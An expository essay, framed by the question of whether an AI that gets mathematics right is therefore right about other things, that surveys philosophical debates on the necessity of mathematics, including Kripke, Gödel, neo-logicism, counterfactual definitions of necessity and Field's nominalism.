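# Are mathematical truths the same in every possible world, and is an AI that gets mathematics right therefore right about other things?

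## The question and the ideas it rests on

Mathematics is the standard example of knowledge that does not depend on who is thinking or on how the world happens to be, so philosophers have often compared it with subjects where agreement is harder to reach, especially morality. In *Précis of Morality and Mathematics*, the philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane (2024) collects several of these comparisons. Plato compared knowledge of the Good with knowledge of geometry. G. E. Moore compared people with mistaken ethical views to a man who adds 5, 7 and 9 and gets 34 because he first added 5 and 7 and got 25.

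AI systems that do well at hard mathematics raise the matter in a new form. Some people infer that a machine which is reliably right about mathematics will be right about other things too. Written out, the inference has five steps:

1. Mathematical truths do not depend on any mind.
2. Mathematical truths hold in every possible world.
3. This AI gets mathematics right.
4. So its reasoning tracks what is true everywhere.
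5. So its beliefs in general are right.

Steps 1 to 3 are premises, and steps 4 and 5 supposedly follow from them. "In general" includes beliefs about the actual world and about right and wrong. Most of the terms in the list have technical meanings that differ slightly from their everyday ones.

### Possible worlds, minds and knowledge

A possible world is a complete way things could have been. It covers everything that exists, so a civilisation in a distant galaxy would belong to the same possible world as the Earth. Presumably there is a possible world in which the Moon never formed, so "the Earth has a moon" is contingent, meaning true in the actual world but not in every possible world. A necessary truth is true in every possible world, and most philosophers would give "there is no largest prime number" as an example.

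"Possible" has wider and narrower senses. Physical possibility is what the laws of nature allow, and logical possibility is whatever involves no contradiction. On the usual view, metaphysical possibility, or how things really could have been, lies between the two. In Clarke-Doane's example, it is logically possible that you had different parents, but metaphysically impossible. "Possible worlds" normally means metaphysically possible worlds, as it does in step 2.

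A fact is mind-independent if it would still be a fact whatever anyone thought. In the interview *Justin Clarke-Doane on Mathematics, Morality, Objectivity, and Reality*, Clarke-Doane tells the physicist Sean Carroll that it is hard to believe two plus two would stop being four if everyone died tomorrow. He prefers a less elementary example because, in ordinary talk, "one plus one is two" often stands in for a point of pure logic about books on tables, which people accept whether or not they believe in numbers. The twin primes conjecture, the claim that infinitely many primes *p* have another prime at *p* + 2, has no such logical counterpart. On this view, people could decide to use the words of the conjecture for something else, but they could not decide whether the conjecture is true.

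A truth is a priori if someone can know it without relying on observation. For example, a person can work out by reasoning alone that there is no largest prime, but someone has to observe Jupiter to find out how many moons it has.

Necessity concerns how things could have been, while apriority concerns how someone could come to know them. Philosophers long treated the two as more or less the same. In the lectures he published as *Naming and Necessity*, Saul Kripke argued that they are distinct and gave examples of each without the other.

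Chemists discovered that water is H₂O. Another possible world might have lakes of a clear, drinkable liquid made of something else. On Kripke's account, that liquid would not be water, because "water" names a particular substance, and its composition makes it that substance. So no possible world contains water that is not H₂O. The statement that water is H₂O is therefore necessary, although people know it only through observation.

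Proper names make the reasoning easier to check. Hesperus (the Evening Star) and Phosphorus (the Morning Star) are the same object, a discovery of astronomy. Ash and Clarke-Doane (2023), in *Intuition and Observation*, lay out the step from there to necessity. It uses a principle called the necessity of identity, where the box means "necessarily":

$$\forall x\,\forall y\,(x = y \rightarrow \Box(x = y))$$

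If *x* and *y* are one thing, they could not have been two. Astronomers found the identity by observation, and it follows from this principle that the identity is necessary. Not everyone accepts the principle. Ross Cameron, whom Ash and Clarke-Doane quote, objects that one defence of it is circular, because the defender has to assume that identity is necessary to show that two names stand for a single object in every world.

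The standard metre gives the opposite case, a statement that is contingent but apparently a priori. Suppose someone fixes the meaning of "one metre" by pointing at a stick and stipulating that a metre is the length of this stick at this moment. That person seems to know, without measuring, that the stick is one metre long at that moment. Yet the stick could have been longer than a metre if somebody had heated it first. According to the University of Notre Dame course notes on Kripke, the stick only fixes which length "one metre" refers to, and the phrase does not mean "whatever length the stick has".

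This second case is shakier than the first, because the person doing the stipulating presumably has to see the stick, which looks like a kind of observation. According to Salmon (2020), in *Naming and Non-necessity*, scepticism on this point led Kripke to replace the metre sentence with a more sophisticated variant. The water example alone shows that not every necessary truth is a priori, but the claim that some a priori truths are contingent needs the metre example or something like it.

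| | Knowable without observation | Known through observation |
|---|---|---|
| **Necessary** | There is no largest prime | Water is H₂O |
| **Contingent** | This stick is one metre long (said by the person who defines the metre by it) | The Earth has a moon |

On the traditional picture, the top right and bottom left boxes are empty. The University of Washington's *Kripke*, a teaching handout, also places Goldbach's conjecture (every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes) in the top right box. That seems too strong, since observation has not established the conjecture. The example is more useful for showing that necessity is separate from knowledge. If the conjecture is true, then on the usual view it is necessarily true, and it was so throughout the centuries when nobody knew whether it was true.

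### Axioms, proofs and what Gödel proved

People usually settle mathematical questions by proof. In the strict sense a formal proof is a finite list of statements. Each one is either an axiom, which is a starting point that nobody proves, or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, and the last line is the statement to be proved. Take two axioms about addition, where *s*(*x*) means "the number after *x*":

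$$x + 0 = x \qquad\qquad x + s(y) = s(x + y)$$

Here 1 is *s*(0) and 2 is *s*(*s*(0)). The second axiom turns *s*(0) + *s*(0) into *s*(*s*(0) + 0). The first turns that into *s*(*s*(0)), so 1 + 1 = 2.

Mathematicians seldom write formal proofs. According to Clarke-Doane in *Mathematics and Metaphilosophy*, they publish arguments that convince experts that a formal proof exists. The formal proof is still the final test of whether a result holds. The four colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Its known proofs rely on computer checks too long for anyone to survey. Some mathematicians find that unsatisfying, but Ash and Clarke-Doane observe that practically nobody denies that the theorem follows.

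Some axioms define a kind of structure. A group, for instance, is any collection with an operation that obeys certain rules, and one may add the axiom that order makes no difference, so that *ab* = *ba*. Only some groups satisfy that axiom, so it makes no sense to ask whether it is simply true. Other axioms seem to describe a definite subject. These include the axioms of arithmetic and, many people think, those of ZFC, the standard theory of sets, from which nearly all ordinary mathematics follows. It seems to make sense to ask whether these axioms are true, but a proof from them can't answer the question because it assumes them. Bertrand Russell held that people believe the axioms because their consequences look right, much as physicists believe a law of nature because its predictions turn out to be correct. Ash and Clarke-Doane discuss this view at length. "Gets mathematics right" in step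 3 might therefore mean being right about what follows from the axioms, or being right about the axioms as well.

Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a mathematical statement can also be true but unprovable in a given formal system. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules so explicit that a mechanical procedure could check whether any given list of formulas is a proof. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* gives a version of his first incompleteness theorem on which any consistent formal system capable of a certain amount of elementary arithmetic is incomplete, meaning that some statement in its language can be neither proved nor disproved in the system.

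The idea behind the proof is short, even if the details are not. Gödel assigned numbers to formulas and to proofs, so that a statement about numbers could double as a statement about what the system *F* proves. He then constructed a statement which, once decoded, amounts to "This sentence is not provable in F", as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Explanation-Gödel and Plausibility-Gödel*, puts it. Suppose the sentence is false. Then *F* proves it, and *F* has proved a falsehood. Suppose it is true. Then *F* cannot prove it. So if *F* proves only truths, the sentence is true and *F* has no proof of it. *F* has no proof of its negation either, because the negation is false. (J. Barkley Rosser later improved the argument so that it assumes only that *F* is consistent.)

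A statement is independent of a set of axioms if it can be neither proved nor refuted from them. The best-known example is the continuum hypothesis, the claim that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. It is independent of ZFC, provided that ZFC is consistent.

Gödel's theorem is about what can be proved within a given formal system, so it does not establish that some truths are beyond all proof. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, anyone can make an unprovable statement provable by adding it as an axiom, though the enlarged system then has an unprovable sentence of its own. However, finding good reason to believe a new axiom is harder than adding it. ZFC cannot prove some arithmetical truths, and to prove them mathematicians would have to go beyond the methods they now regard as unproblematic.

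Some mathematical theories are complete, including the theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication and the standard formal version of Euclidean geometry. Outside mathematics, the incompleteness theorem often doesn't apply because there is no formal system. A Mathematical Association of America review of Torkel Franzén's book on misuses of the theorem mentions theology and law as examples. It is disputed whether the theorem counts against machines in a way that it does not count against people.

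### Realism and objectivity

Realism about mathematics is the usual name for step 1, the view that mathematical statements are true or false independently of what anyone thinks or says. Clarke-Doane's *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath* (2024) defines a realist about an area more strictly, as someone who believes that some of its atomic sentences, interpreted at face value, are independently true. An atomic sentence is one of the simplest kind, such as "7 is prime". Interpreted at face value, that sentence is about the number 7, just as "Mars is red" is about Mars, so if it is true, the number 7 exists. The number can't be observed, which is why realists often become platonists, who hold that mathematics describes abstract objects outside space and time.

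Ash and Clarke-Doane define objectivity as the idea that in a disagreement only one party can be right. Euclid's parallel postulate shows that this differs from realism, though the two sound alike. According to the postulate, if two straight lines cross a third so that the inner angles on one side add up to less than 180°, the two lines must meet on that side. This is true in Euclidean geometry, but in hyperbolic geometry, which is consistent if Euclidean geometry is, the lines need not meet.

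Whether the parallel postulate is true presumably has one answer if the question is about physical space. Clarke-Doane argues in *Objectivity and Evaluation* that it has no single answer as a question of pure mathematics, and that a realist can accept this. The postulate is true of Euclidean lines and false of hyperbolic lines, whatever anyone thinks about it, so someone who affirms it and someone who denies it may each be right about the lines they have in mind. Geometry is therefore an example of realism without objectivity, and a persuasive one, since even committed platonists treat geometry this way.

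Clarke-Doane also argues for the opposite combination, objectivity without realism, with a more contentious example. Two people share a car and disagree about whether to turn left. They cannot settle it by agreeing that each is right in a different sense of "ought", because the car will go only one way. Such practical questions need a single answer, yet on his view no fact settles them, not even a moral fact. He also holds that realism and objectivity are in tension, since a sufficiently plentiful reality would make both sides of many disputes right.

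People confuse realism with objectivity partly because of vocabulary. Ash and Clarke-Doane note that J. L. Mackie, a leading critic of moral realism, used "objective" to mean independent of minds and language, which they call "realism". People also confuse the two because they do go together for ordinary factual questions. There is one physical universe, so if two astronomers disagree about how many moons Jupiter has, and the answer does not depend on them, at most one of them is right. Carroll makes this mistake when introducing his interview. He asks whether moral beliefs reflect something "objectively out there in the world", then at once corrects himself, because his guest's main point is that being real and being objective are different.

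### What "universal" can mean

People impressed by mathematics often call it universal. Massimo Pigliucci, in a passage Clarke-Doane quotes, denies that there is a universal morality in the sense that mathematical theorems are universal. "Universal" can mean at least three things, and each can be true without the others.

One idea is that mathematics is true in every possible world. This is a claim about necessity, not about what people believe. If Kripke is right, "Water is H₂O" is true in every possible world, even though nobody knew it for most of history.

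Another is that every mind accepts it, or would on reflection. Even a principle as basic as the law of excluded middle, by which every statement is either true or has a true negation, may not meet this standard, since Ash and Clarke-Doane point to a school of logicians who reject it. And a claim that every mind accepts need not be true in every possible world. Every mind that considered "something is thinking" would presumably agree, but there could have been a world with no minds, where the claim would be false.

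The remaining claim is that mathematics is informative about every subject. It is appealing because nearly every science uses mathematics. Clarke-Doane describes the best theories of the physical world as "up to their ears in mathematics", and asks how the central equation of quantum mechanics could express an independent fact if there were no independent facts about vectors. But a subject can use mathematics without getting its facts from it. For example, arithmetic applies to every invoice in a company's accounts, but the amounts come from the invoices.

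Step 2 of the inference is the claim about possible worlds. "Everywhere" in step 4 could have any of the three meanings, but step 5 is about every subject.

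## The view that mathematics is the same in every possible world

Most philosophers accept step 2 of the inference, and many treat mathematics as the clearest case of necessary truth. Elgin (2020), in *Counterfactual Logic and the Necessity of Mathematics*, gives the usual contrast. Hillary Clinton could have won the 2016 presidential election, and the laws of physics might have been very different, but there is no possible world in which every Fermat number is prime. A Fermat number has the form $2^{2^n}+1$, and the sixth, 4,294,967,297, is not prime because it equals 641 × 6,700,417. It is hard to see what could have made that product different.

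On the orthodox view, mathematical truths are metaphysically necessary, and the same mathematical objects exist in every possible world. Bacon (2023) finds both claims in Kripke. A platonist who accepts them thinks that the number 7 exists in every possible world, including worlds without people or matter.

### The puzzle about where the necessity comes from

Mathematicians do not seem to have established that mathematics is the same in every possible world. They prove, for example, that there is no largest prime, without adding that this is necessarily true. In *Modality in mathematics*, the logician Wilfrid Hodges holds that putting "necessarily" in front of a theorem would add nothing mathematically significant.

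Mathematicians use words like "can" and "might", but rarely to talk about other possible worlds. When they write that one system "can be embedded" in another, they mean only that an embedding exists. Hodges thinks the "can" adds "a certain human colouring", as though a person were carrying out part of the mathematics. "Various answers might be correct" means that nobody has yet found out which answer is correct. If mathematicians show only that mathematical claims are true, it seems that philosophers have to give some reason for thinking the claims are necessary. *The Necessity of Mathematics* (Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne 2018) starts from this puzzle.

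Some defend this view by appealing to intuition. Nobody can conceive of two and two making five, which is perhaps evidence that it is impossible. Elgin says this might justify the belief that mathematics is necessary, but would not explain what makes it necessary. Intuition is also little help with hard cases. Someone who does not know whether Goldbach's conjecture is true can apparently imagine it being true and imagine it being false, yet on the orthodox view one of those outcomes is impossible.

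Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne asked various philosophers why mathematics should be necessary. The most common answer was some version of logicism, the view that mathematics reduces to logic, which is presumably necessary if anything is.

### Arithmetic from logic

Frege and Russell hoped to reduce mathematics to logic. Their modern successors, the neo-logicists, hope to reduce a part of it, usually arithmetic, and they add a principle about numbers to the logic they start from. The best-known is Hume's Principle, which says that the number of *F*s equals the number of *G*s exactly when the *F*s and the *G*s pair off one to one:

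$$\#F = \#G \;\leftrightarrow\; F \approx G$$

A waiter can tell that a table has as many forks as knives by pairing them off, without counting either. Under Hume's Principle, two collections have the same number of members exactly when their members can be paired one to one. This is an example of an abstraction principle, and the usual axioms for the whole numbers follow from it.

Necessity then passes from the principle to the theorems. Suppose we can prove by logic alone that if the principle *H* is true, so is the theorem *T*. Logical truths are necessary, so □(*H* → *T*). Even in the weakest standard modal logic, it follows that if *H* is necessary, so is *T*.

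Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne consider this more promising than an appeal to intuition, but they think it falls short. The method covers only what the system can prove, and by Gödel's theorem the system cannot prove every truth of arithmetic. Elgin thinks they give up too early. Gödel's theorem applies to systems whose axioms a machine could recognise, and a neo-logicist might not need that restriction. For example, one could allow a rule that infers "every number is *F*" from infinitely many separate results, one for each number. Nobody could write out such a proof, but the neo-logicist is trying to explain what makes arithmetic necessary, not how people learn it.

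A more serious difficulty is that the abstraction principle must itself be necessary. Neo-logicists tend to call it a conceptual truth, roughly one that holds because of what "number" means, but Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne distrust that notion. Hume's Principle also implies that there are infinitely many numbers, so someone who suspects that numbers might not have existed is unlikely to grant that it holds in every possible world.

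Although Bob Hale is a leading neo-logicist, in *What is Absolute Necessity?* (2012) he counts arithmetical truths as absolutely necessary but not logically necessary. By "absolutely necessary" he means that they would have been true no matter what else had been true. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne also look for the necessity of mathematics in claims about what would have been the case.

### The fixed membership of sets

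Hannes Leitgeb (2018), in *Why pure mathematical truths are metaphysically necessary*, starts from set theory instead. A chess club can gain a member and still be the same club, but a set cannot. The set {2, 3, 5} could not have contained 7, because any set containing 7 would have been a different set. In symbols:

$$x \in y \rightarrow \Box(x \in y) \qquad\qquad x \notin y \rightarrow \Box(x \notin y)$$

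Statements in the language of set theory combine statements about membership using words like "not", "and" and "every". If mathematicians can restate all of pure mathematics in this language, and facts about membership are the same in every possible world, then the truths of pure mathematics seem to be the same in every possible world too. The argument does not depend on what anyone can prove, so it covers the continuum hypothesis or its negation, whichever is true.

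Fixed membership means that the actual sets could not have had different members, but it does not rule out a world with extra sets. "No set has property *P*" could then be true in the actual world and false in that one. So the argument also requires that the same sets exist in every possible world. Part of this requirement is the Barcan formula, a principle that rules out worlds containing things that do not actually exist. Leitgeb notes that Øystein Linnebo rejects the formula in his theory of sets, but adds that Linnebo's "necessarily" does not express metaphysical necessity there. Anyone who thinks there could have been more sets, or none, will still want a reason to accept that the same sets exist in every world.

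Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne accept that membership is fixed, but they find it less obvious that all of pure mathematics can be restated in terms of sets. And if numbers are not sets, the set-theoretic version of "7 is prime" is not about the number 7, so showing that this version is necessary would not immediately show that the original is necessary.

### Defining necessity by what would have been

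Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne think mathematicians were committed to the necessity of their theorems all along, because of how they use "would". Their argument begins with counterfactuals. On the standard account, due to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, "if *A* were true, *B* would be true" holds when *B* is true in the possible worlds most like the actual one in which *A* is true. The usual symbol for this is *A* □→ *B*. With ¬ for "not" and ⊥ for a contradiction, they define necessity as follows:

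$$\Box A \;=_{\text{df}}\; \neg A \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} \bot$$

*A* is necessary if a contradiction would have been true had *A* been false. No possible world contains a true contradiction, so this counterfactual can hold only if there is no possible world where *A* is false. Conversely, if there is no such world, the counterfactual is true by default, just as "every unicorn in this room is asleep" is true of a room with no unicorns.

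Timothy Williamson reached the same result without relying on a picture of worlds. He used two principles, where ◇ means "possibly":

$$\Box(A \rightarrow B) \rightarrow (A \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} B)$$

$$(A \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} B) \rightarrow (\Diamond A \rightarrow \Diamond B)$$

According to the upper principle, if *A* could not be true without *B*, then *B* would be true if *A* were. According to the lower principle, anything that would be true if some possible thing were true is itself possible. Together, they imply that *A* is necessary exactly when a contradiction would be true if *A* were false. If a contradiction would be true if *A* were false, then *A* cannot be false, because the lower principle would make a contradiction possible. Conversely, if *A* is necessary, it cannot be false at all, so it cannot be false without a contradiction being true. By the upper principle,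 a contradiction would then be true if *A* were false.

Mathematicians use counterfactuals constantly, though they often split them across two sentences. For example, a textbook on computability starts from the supposition that there were a machine computing a certain function, then describes how many states it would have. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne therefore think that mathematicians can express necessity without having a word for it.

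### Counterfactual Deduction and the largest prime

The argument depends on a rule that they call Counterfactual Deduction. Write Γ for results already established, and let ⊢ mean that mathematicians could prove what follows it from what precedes it, by their ordinary standards of proof:

$$\text{If } \Gamma, A \vdash B, \text{ then } \Gamma \vdash A \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} B$$

So if established results together with *A* prove *B*, one may conclude from the established results that *B* would be true if *A* were.

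Logic doesn't guarantee that an established fact would still hold under a supposition, and for ordinary subjects it sometimes wouldn't. Suppose we have established that Anna is in her house. If the house is on fire, then Anna is in a burning house. But we can't conclude that if the house were on fire, Anna would be in a burning house, because she would probably have left. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne therefore need evidence that mathematicians treat established mathematical facts as still holding under any mathematical supposition.

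The best evidence for this view is proof by contradiction. The proof that there is no largest prime, for example, starts by supposing that there is one. There would then be only finitely many primes, and one could multiply them all together and add 1. Dividing the result by any prime would leave a remainder of 1, so no prime would divide it. This contradicts the fact that every whole number above 1 has a prime divisor.

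If 13 were the largest prime, for example, the number would be

$$2 \times 3 \times 5 \times 7 \times 11 \times 13 + 1 = 30{,}031$$

None of the six primes up to 13 divides 30,031, which is the product of two larger primes, 59 and 509. Mathematicians keep the facts about division fixed and conclude that supposing there is a largest prime leads to a contradiction. Nobody responds to the proof by saying that those facts might have been different if there had been a largest prime.

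The proof that there is no largest prime derives a contradiction from established facts and the assumption that there is one. By Counterfactual Deduction, the established facts therefore prove that a contradiction would be true if there were a largest prime. By the definition of necessity, this means they prove that there is necessarily no largest prime.

The general argument covers truths that nobody has proved. Take any statement *A* of pure mathematics:

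1. $A, \neg A \vdash \bot$. A statement and its negation together give a contradiction.
2. $A \vdash \neg A \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} \bot$. This follows by Counterfactual Deduction, with *A* in the role of the established result.
3. $A \vdash \Box A$. This is line 2 rewritten using the definition of necessity.
4. $\vdash A \rightarrow \Box A$. If one can prove something by assuming *A*, one can prove "if *A*, then that thing". Logicians call this the Deduction Theorem.

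Line 4 holds whether or not anyone knows that *A* is true, so it applies to Goldbach's conjecture or its negation, whichever is true. The same goes for the continuum hypothesis. Incompleteness therefore does not limit this argument in the way it limits neo-logicism.

Substitution gives further results. Replacing *A* with "possibly *A*" in line 4, for instance, gives "if *A* is possible, then it is necessarily possible". Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne show that mathematicians could use this method to prove every mathematical instance of the laws of S5, the logic that most philosophers accept for metaphysical necessity. For mathematical statements, being true, being possibly true and being necessarily true are equivalent. This equivalence would be absurd for statements about elections, but the orthodox view implies it for pure mathematics.

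They claim that anyone who doubts that mathematics is necessary is disagreeing with how mathematicians reason. They do not claim that counterfactuals make mathematics necessary, whereas Leitgeb does try to explain why it is necessary.

### Suppositions that could not have been true

On the orthodox view, there could not have been a largest prime, so a counterfactual that begins "if there were a largest prime" supposes something impossible. Such counterfactuals are called counterpossibles. On the standard account, they are all true by default because the supposition is true in no possible world, but some of them seem false.

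Dickson, in *Against Vacuism*, uses an example from physics. Niels Bohr's theory of the atom was inconsistent because it represented orbiting electrons as both radiating energy and not radiating it. Physicists can still argue that if the theory had been true, an electron in its lowest energy state would have had a certain angular momentum, which experiments show it does not have. But if all counterpossibles are true, it is also true that the electron would not have had that angular momentum. Dickson doubts that physicists would accept both claims.

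Elgin also discusses a case within mathematics, from Matthias Jenny, about which problems an algorithm could solve. No algorithm can decide, for every sentence of predicate logic, whether it is valid, and none can decide, for every sentence of arithmetic, whether it is true. Specialists say that even if the validity problem were solvable, the arithmetic problem would not be. This sounds true and the opposite claim sounds false, although both rest on the same impossible supposition. Baron, Colyvan and Ripley (2017) also use such suppositions in *How Mathematics Can Make a Difference*, where they model impossible changes to mathematics and trace the differences these would make to physical facts that mathematics helps to explain.

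Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne reply that they need only half of their definition, the step from "a contradiction would be true if *A* were false" to "*A* is necessary". Philosophers who think some counterpossibles are false usually accept that step. On the standard kind of account, anyone who rejects it must accept that some impossible world is more like the actual world than some possible world is. Clarke-Doane is one of the few who accept this.

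The reply protects the definition, but Counterfactual Deduction is still open to objection. Established results show that the validity problem is unsolvable. Adding the supposition that it is solvable produces a contradiction, from which anything can be proved, including that the arithmetic problem is solvable. Counterfactual Deduction then implies that the arithmetic problem would be solvable if the validity problem were, which is the claim specialists reject.

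Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne accept this consequence and say that people who reject such claims are mistaken, though they admit that these people include mathematicians. For example, the axiom of choice allows a proof of the Banach–Tarski theorem, which says that a ball can be cut into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls of the original size. Mathematicians tend to deny that if the axiom were false, the theorem would still be provable from the truths of set theory. If the axiom is true, the counterfactual they deny is true by default.

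The proposed explanation is that people use a mental shortcut. When they accept "if *A*, then not *B*", they automatically reject "if *A*, then *B*". This works well when *A* is possible but leads to errors when *A* is impossible. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne learned of these denials from conversations with mathematicians and found none in published mathematics, so they regard the errors as a small part of mathematical practice.

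Dickson has a more charitable explanation, on which the mathematicians need not be making a mistake. Sometimes people suppose something to find out whether it is true, as in a proof by contradiction, and then they keep every established fact. At other times they want to know what things would be like if it were true, and then they give up whatever conflicts with it. This explanation also makes the evidence for Counterfactual Deduction look more selective, since Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne trust what mathematicians say in proofs by contradiction but correct what they say when comparing axioms. They may be right to do so, because the shortcut causes errors elsewhere, but mathematical practice alone does not settle the matter.

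### Whether "would" is only a way of writing

"Would" may also be just a matter of style. The proof about primes still works when rewritten with "is" throughout. If so, the counterfactuals in mathematics might have no more to do with other possible worlds than the phrase "can be embedded" does.

Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne answer by pointing to applied mathematics. An engineer defending a bridge design may work out what would have happened under a different design, assuming that the same arithmetic would have applied. Physicists assume this even when they reason about particles that obey laws they think are physically impossible. If the mathematics might have changed along with the physical facts, it is hard to see how engineers and physicists could rely on their conclusions.

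This seems to be the best argument for the orthodox view, partly because it does not depend on the grammar of textbooks. But the reasoning may work for another reason. Suppose a player rolls a six with a red die and a three with a green one, and says, "If the green die had come up six, I would have had two sixes." The player is tacitly assuming that the red die would still have shown a six. Perhaps people hold mathematics fixed in the same way, considering only worlds where the actual mathematical truths hold. Their counterfactuals would then be true even if mathematics could have been different.

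Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne use a story to show that ignoring possibilities can be dangerous. They imagine a community in which, by luck, nothing has ever exploded. Its members consider only worlds without explosions when they use counterfactuals, so one of them can truly say, "If I were to set fire to that gunpowder, nothing bad would happen." Engineers who ignored worlds with different mathematics would run a similar risk if a design change could easily have led to such a world.

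Someone who thinks mathematics is contingent can reply that worlds with different mathematics are so remote that no ordinary change could have led to one. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne grant that this reply is natural. They object that if people tacitly excluded such worlds when using counterfactuals, they could not test the idea, because their counterfactuals would come out true whether the worlds were remote or not. The restriction would also complicate the step from a pure theorem to its applications, which seems straightforward. These objections favor the orthodox explanation as simpler, but they do not rule out the alternative.

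### Elgin's collapse result

Elgin accepts that the derivation is valid but draws a surprising consequence from its assumptions. It concerns the material conditional, the "if … then" of elementary logic, written *A* → *B*. A material conditional is false only when *A* is true and *B* is false, so "if Paris is in Italy, then the Moon is made of cheese" counts as true. Counterfactuals normally require more than that. Within pure mathematics, however, Counterfactual Deduction removes the difference:

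1. $A \rightarrow B,\; A \vdash B$. This is ordinary modus ponens.
2. $A \rightarrow B \vdash A \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} B$. This follows by Counterfactual Deduction.
3. $\vdash (A \rightarrow B) \rightarrow (A \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} B)$. This follows by the Deduction Theorem.

For the reverse direction, modus ponens also works for counterfactuals, so *A* □→ *B* and *A* together prove *B*. The Deduction Theorem then gives (*A* □→ *B*) → (*A* → *B*). Given both directions, *A* □→ *B* is true exactly when *A* → *B* is.

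If mathematics is the same in every possible world, adding a condition can never turn a true mathematical counterfactual into a false one. Everyday counterfactuals do not seem to work like that. If Tim took the aspirin he would be fine, but if he took the aspirin and the cyanide he would not be. Elgin offers a parallel from arithmetic: if 6 were added to 7 the result would be 13, but if 5 were also subtracted it would be 8.

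The arithmetical example is not very convincing. It describes someone carrying out operations one after another, which is the human colouring that Hodges warned about. In pure mathematics, 7 + 6 = 13 and 7 + 6 − 5 = 8 are just two true equations. The case about algorithms is harder to dismiss. Specialists say that the arithmetic problem would be unsolvable even if the validity problem were solvable, but they would not say that it would be unsolvable if both problems were solvable.

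A defender of the orthodox view can accept the collapse, because it follows from the standard account of counterfactuals if mathematics is necessary. When *A* is a true mathematical statement, the closest world in which it is true is the actual one, so the counterfactual is true just when *B* is. When *A* is false, it is impossible, and both conditionals are true by default. So the collapse does not show that mathematics is contingent.

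The evidence from mathematicians' language is weaker if a plain "if … then" could replace every "would" in pure mathematics without changing whether any statement is true. It is then unclear why the "would" is evidence about other possible worlds. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne could point again to engineering, but Elgin replies that adding a condition to an engineering counterfactual can make it false. A pulley twice the size could lift a heavy box, but not if it were also made of twine. If the rules of the derivation cover engineering counterfactuals, they give wrong answers. If they don't, the counterfactuals of pure mathematics still look replaceable. The argument from applications can perhaps stand without Counterfactual Deduction, but it then argues that the orthodox view best explains successful reasoning, rather than proving that view.

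In a draft of the same paper, Elgin attributes the problem to combining the Deduction Theorem with modal logic. Line 3 of the main derivation goes from assuming *A* to concluding that *A* is necessary. That would be a mistake with ordinary statements, since we cannot assume that it is raining and conclude that it is necessarily raining. The step is safe if the statements could not have had a different truth value, but that is what the argument is supposed to establish. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne can reply that they took the rule from mathematicians and did not assume the conclusion, but a sceptic can answer that the rule is plausible only to people who already think mathematics is necessary. In *Intentionality of mathematical discourse*, Tselishchev also rejects the claim that the necessity of mathematics can be proved within mathematics, on the grounds that it illegitimately mixes metaphysics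 with mathematical logic.

### How much necessity the argument gives

If the derivation succeeds, it shows that mathematical truths would have held whatever else had been the case, which is necessity as defined by counterfactuals. The orthodox view often comes with a further thesis, which Bacon also finds in Kripke, that metaphysical necessity is the broadest kind of necessity. The derivation does not establish this thesis, so it leaves open a broader sense of "could" in which mathematics could have been different, even though no ordinary counterfactual would show this.

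The case for step 2 is still fairly strong when "could have been" is used in its ordinary sense. People successfully apply the same mathematics to situations that differ from the actual one in almost every other way, and the orthodox view explains this more simply than its rivals. The support is weaker for disputed axioms than for arithmetic, because mathematicians explore what would follow if the axiom of choice failed.

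Step 2 also covers only pure mathematics. If the orthodox view is right, 8 is necessarily greater than 7. The statement that the Sun has more than seven planets also uses a number, but it is contingent.

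## The view that mathematics could have been different

The philosopher Hartry Field thinks that numbers do not exist but could have. On his view, "7 is prime" is strictly false because 7 does not exist, but it would have been true if numbers had existed. Field reached this position while answering an influential argument that numbers do exist.

### Science without numbers

W. V. Quine and Hilary Putnam argued that anyone who accepts modern physics ought to believe in numbers. Newton's law of gravitation, for example, gives the force between two bodies as

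$$F = \frac{G\,m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

The letters stand for numbers, such as those that measure the two masses and the distance between them. Read at face value, the law can be true only if those numbers exist. It seems inconsistent to accept the law because its predictions succeed and then deny that things it is about exist. Physicists similarly believe in electrons because their best theories need them.

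This indispensability argument depends on the premise that science cannot do without numbers. In *Science Without Numbers* (1980), Field tried to show that it can. He is a nominalist, which means he denies that abstract objects exist. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Nominalism* classes his programme as "reconstructive" because it rebuilds scientific theories in other terms.

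Some statements are easy to rebuild. "The number of apples is 2" seems to mention a number, but elementary logic can express the same information about the apples without one (*A* means "is an apple"):

$$\exists x\,\exists y\,\big(x \neq y \,\wedge\, \forall z\,(Az \leftrightarrow (z = x \vee z = y))\big)$$

In words, there are an *x* and a *y*, they are different, and they are the only apples. Distances are harder to describe without numbers. Field says that the points in one pair are as far apart as the points in another, instead of saying that the points in each pair are five metres apart. He restated Newton's theory of gravitation using such comparisons between points of space and time. He also relied on representation theorems, which show that one can assign numbers to the points so that the numerical distances match the comparisons. The numbers then label facts that hold without them.

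Field also had to explain why mathematics is so useful if it is false. *A Reductio Ad Surdum?* (Hale and Wright 1994) summarises his answer, which is that good mathematics is conservative. This means that adding a mathematical theory to any collection of number-free statements never yields a number-free conclusion that did not already follow from those statements. Suppose a bowl contains exactly two apples, exactly three pears and nothing else. Arithmetic quickly shows that it contains exactly five things, but logic alone would show the same thing more slowly. So for Field arithmetic is a reliable shortcut, and "7 is prime" is correct in roughly the way that "Oliver Twist was born in a workhouse" is correct. Philosophers call this view fictionalism.

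Newton's theory is only one theory, and it is outdated. Frank Arntzenius and Cian Dorr later extended the approach to the mathematics of general relativity, but David Malament doubted from the start that it would work for quantum mechanics. The premise that science needs numbers is therefore still disputed.

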